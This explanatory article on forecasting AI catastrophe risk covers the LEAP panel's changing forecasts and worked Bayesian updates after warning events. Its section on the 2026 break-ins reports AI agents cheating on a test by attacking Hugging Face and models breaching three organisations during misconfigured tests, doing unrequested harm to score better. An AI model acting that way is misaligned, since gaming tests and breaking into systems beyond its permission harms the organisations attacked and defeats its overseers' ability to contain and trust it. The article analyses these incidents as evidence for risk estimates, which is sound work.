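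But people can also neglect rare events. In experiments by the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues in 2004, people who learned the odds through experience, instead of reading them, gave rare outcomes too little weight. People have only experienced years without human extinction, so they may give it too little weight too. The Mathematical Olympiad result, which had a forecast of 2.3%, shows that events with low forecasts do happen. But it is weak evidence that forecasts are too low, since about one in 43 such events should occur even if the forecasts are accurate. Because the evidence points both ways, a reader can't tell whether a forecast of 0.38% is more likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low.

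### How the LEAP panel has changed its forecasts

Since summer 2025, the experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel have raised their expectations of AI's effect on society, though not by much. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them to place AI in 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 ("century"), agriculture at 9 ("millennium") and the rise of humans at 10 ("epoch"). In April and May 2026 it repeated the question, and compared the answers of people who had replied both times:

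| | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

About 74% of people stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than one level. The superforecasters changed most. They now expect progress almost as fast as the experts do, and faster on some questions. Their median date for AI to succeed four times out of five on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours is 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

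Progress has still repeatedly been faster than the panel's short-term forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved only one each but three between them, so the best single score rose more sharply than the number of problems that at least one model could solve. Even so, the panel underestimated progress, as forecasters did in the 2022 tournament. In spring 2026 the panel also forecast AI's progress on software tasks, and within weeks AI had made most of the progress expected for the year.

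It is unclear whether the panel has become more worried as well as more impressed. The experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Those answers come from May and June 2026, and the institute has not yet published a second round to compare them with. In September it launched a dashboard that shows several language models' forecasts of catastrophic risks in close to real time. The dashboard will show how the forecasts change after news, but not whether they change by the right amount.

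### Revising a forecast after a warning event

A forecaster can work out how much a warning event should change their forecast. For example, a forecaster might start with the experts' 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, which is odds of 2 to 98. They then learn of an event that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. Tripling the odds gives 6 to 98, so the new forecast is 6/104, or about 5.8%.

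Most worried people are not certain of catastrophe, and that makes the change smaller. Suppose the high-risk view instead implies a 20% chance of catastrophe and the low-risk view implies 0.5%. An overall forecast of 2% then means giving the high-risk view a probability of 1 in 13, or odds of 1 to 12. The same event raises those odds to 3 to 12, which is 20%. The overall forecast becomes

0.20 × 20% + 0.80 × 0.5% = 4.4%.

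More warning events could raise this forecast further, but never above 20% unless the forecaster also revises what the high-risk view implies.

A period without incidents should lower the forecast. If an incident had a 30% chance under the high-risk view and a 10% chance under the low-risk view, its absence multiplies the odds of the high-risk view by 70/90, reducing a 2% probability to about 1.6%. Someone who raises their forecast after every incident but never lowers it when none occurs will eventually overestimate the risk, whatever its true level.

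### The break-ins of 2026

This method is well suited to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents tried to cheat on a test. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

How far these events should move a forecast depends on how likely each view made them beforehand. The table starts from 2% and treats the high-risk view as certainty of catastrophe, as in the first calculation. The probabilities are illustrative:

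| Opinion of the break-ins | Chance under the high-risk view | Chance under the low-risk view | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surprise to people who thought AI was safe | 50% | 10% | 9.3% |
| Three times as likely under the high-risk view | 30% | 10% | 5.8% |
| Expected by nearly everyone | 80% | 60% | 2.6% |

The argument for a large update is that many sceptics relied on developers to contain their systems, and the developers failed. The agents also did harm that nobody had asked for, in order to score better on a test. This is close to worried researchers' prediction that a system pursuing a harmless goal would break rules that stood in its way. So many agents were involved that a one-off malfunction is an unlikely explanation, and the disclosures by two companies suggest that the problem is not limited to one developer.

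People who favour a small update can reply that a low forecast of catastrophe does not imply a low forecast of incidents. The LEAP panel's superforecasters gave a 70% chance of a deadly or very costly AI incident by 2050. Cheating on a test is also very different from trying to take power. The two companies' cases may share a cause, such as capable agents in poorly secured tests. Treating them as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of three, would raise the forecast from 2% to 15.5%, but if one cause explains both, the forecast should be much closer to 5.8%.

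Warnings can also make people safer. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some LEAP panellists expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Governments had begun to act before the Hugging Face attack. On 12 June the United States suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. If a forecaster puts the risk at 5.8% after the break-ins but expects the response to remove a third of it, their final estimate should be 3.9%.

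The case for a modest update is stronger. The break-ins are good evidence that companies can't reliably contain their agents, and anyone who assumed otherwise should change that part of their forecast sharply. They are much weaker evidence about whether an escaped system could kill 800 million people, which is what the sceptics mainly doubt. A likelihood ratio of about two, which would raise 2% to 3.9%, seems reasonable for someone who already expected serious accidents. But that ratio is a judgment made after the break-ins, when it is easy to believe that one's own view predicted them. Forecasters could avoid this problem next time by writing down both probabilities in the ratio before an incident happens.
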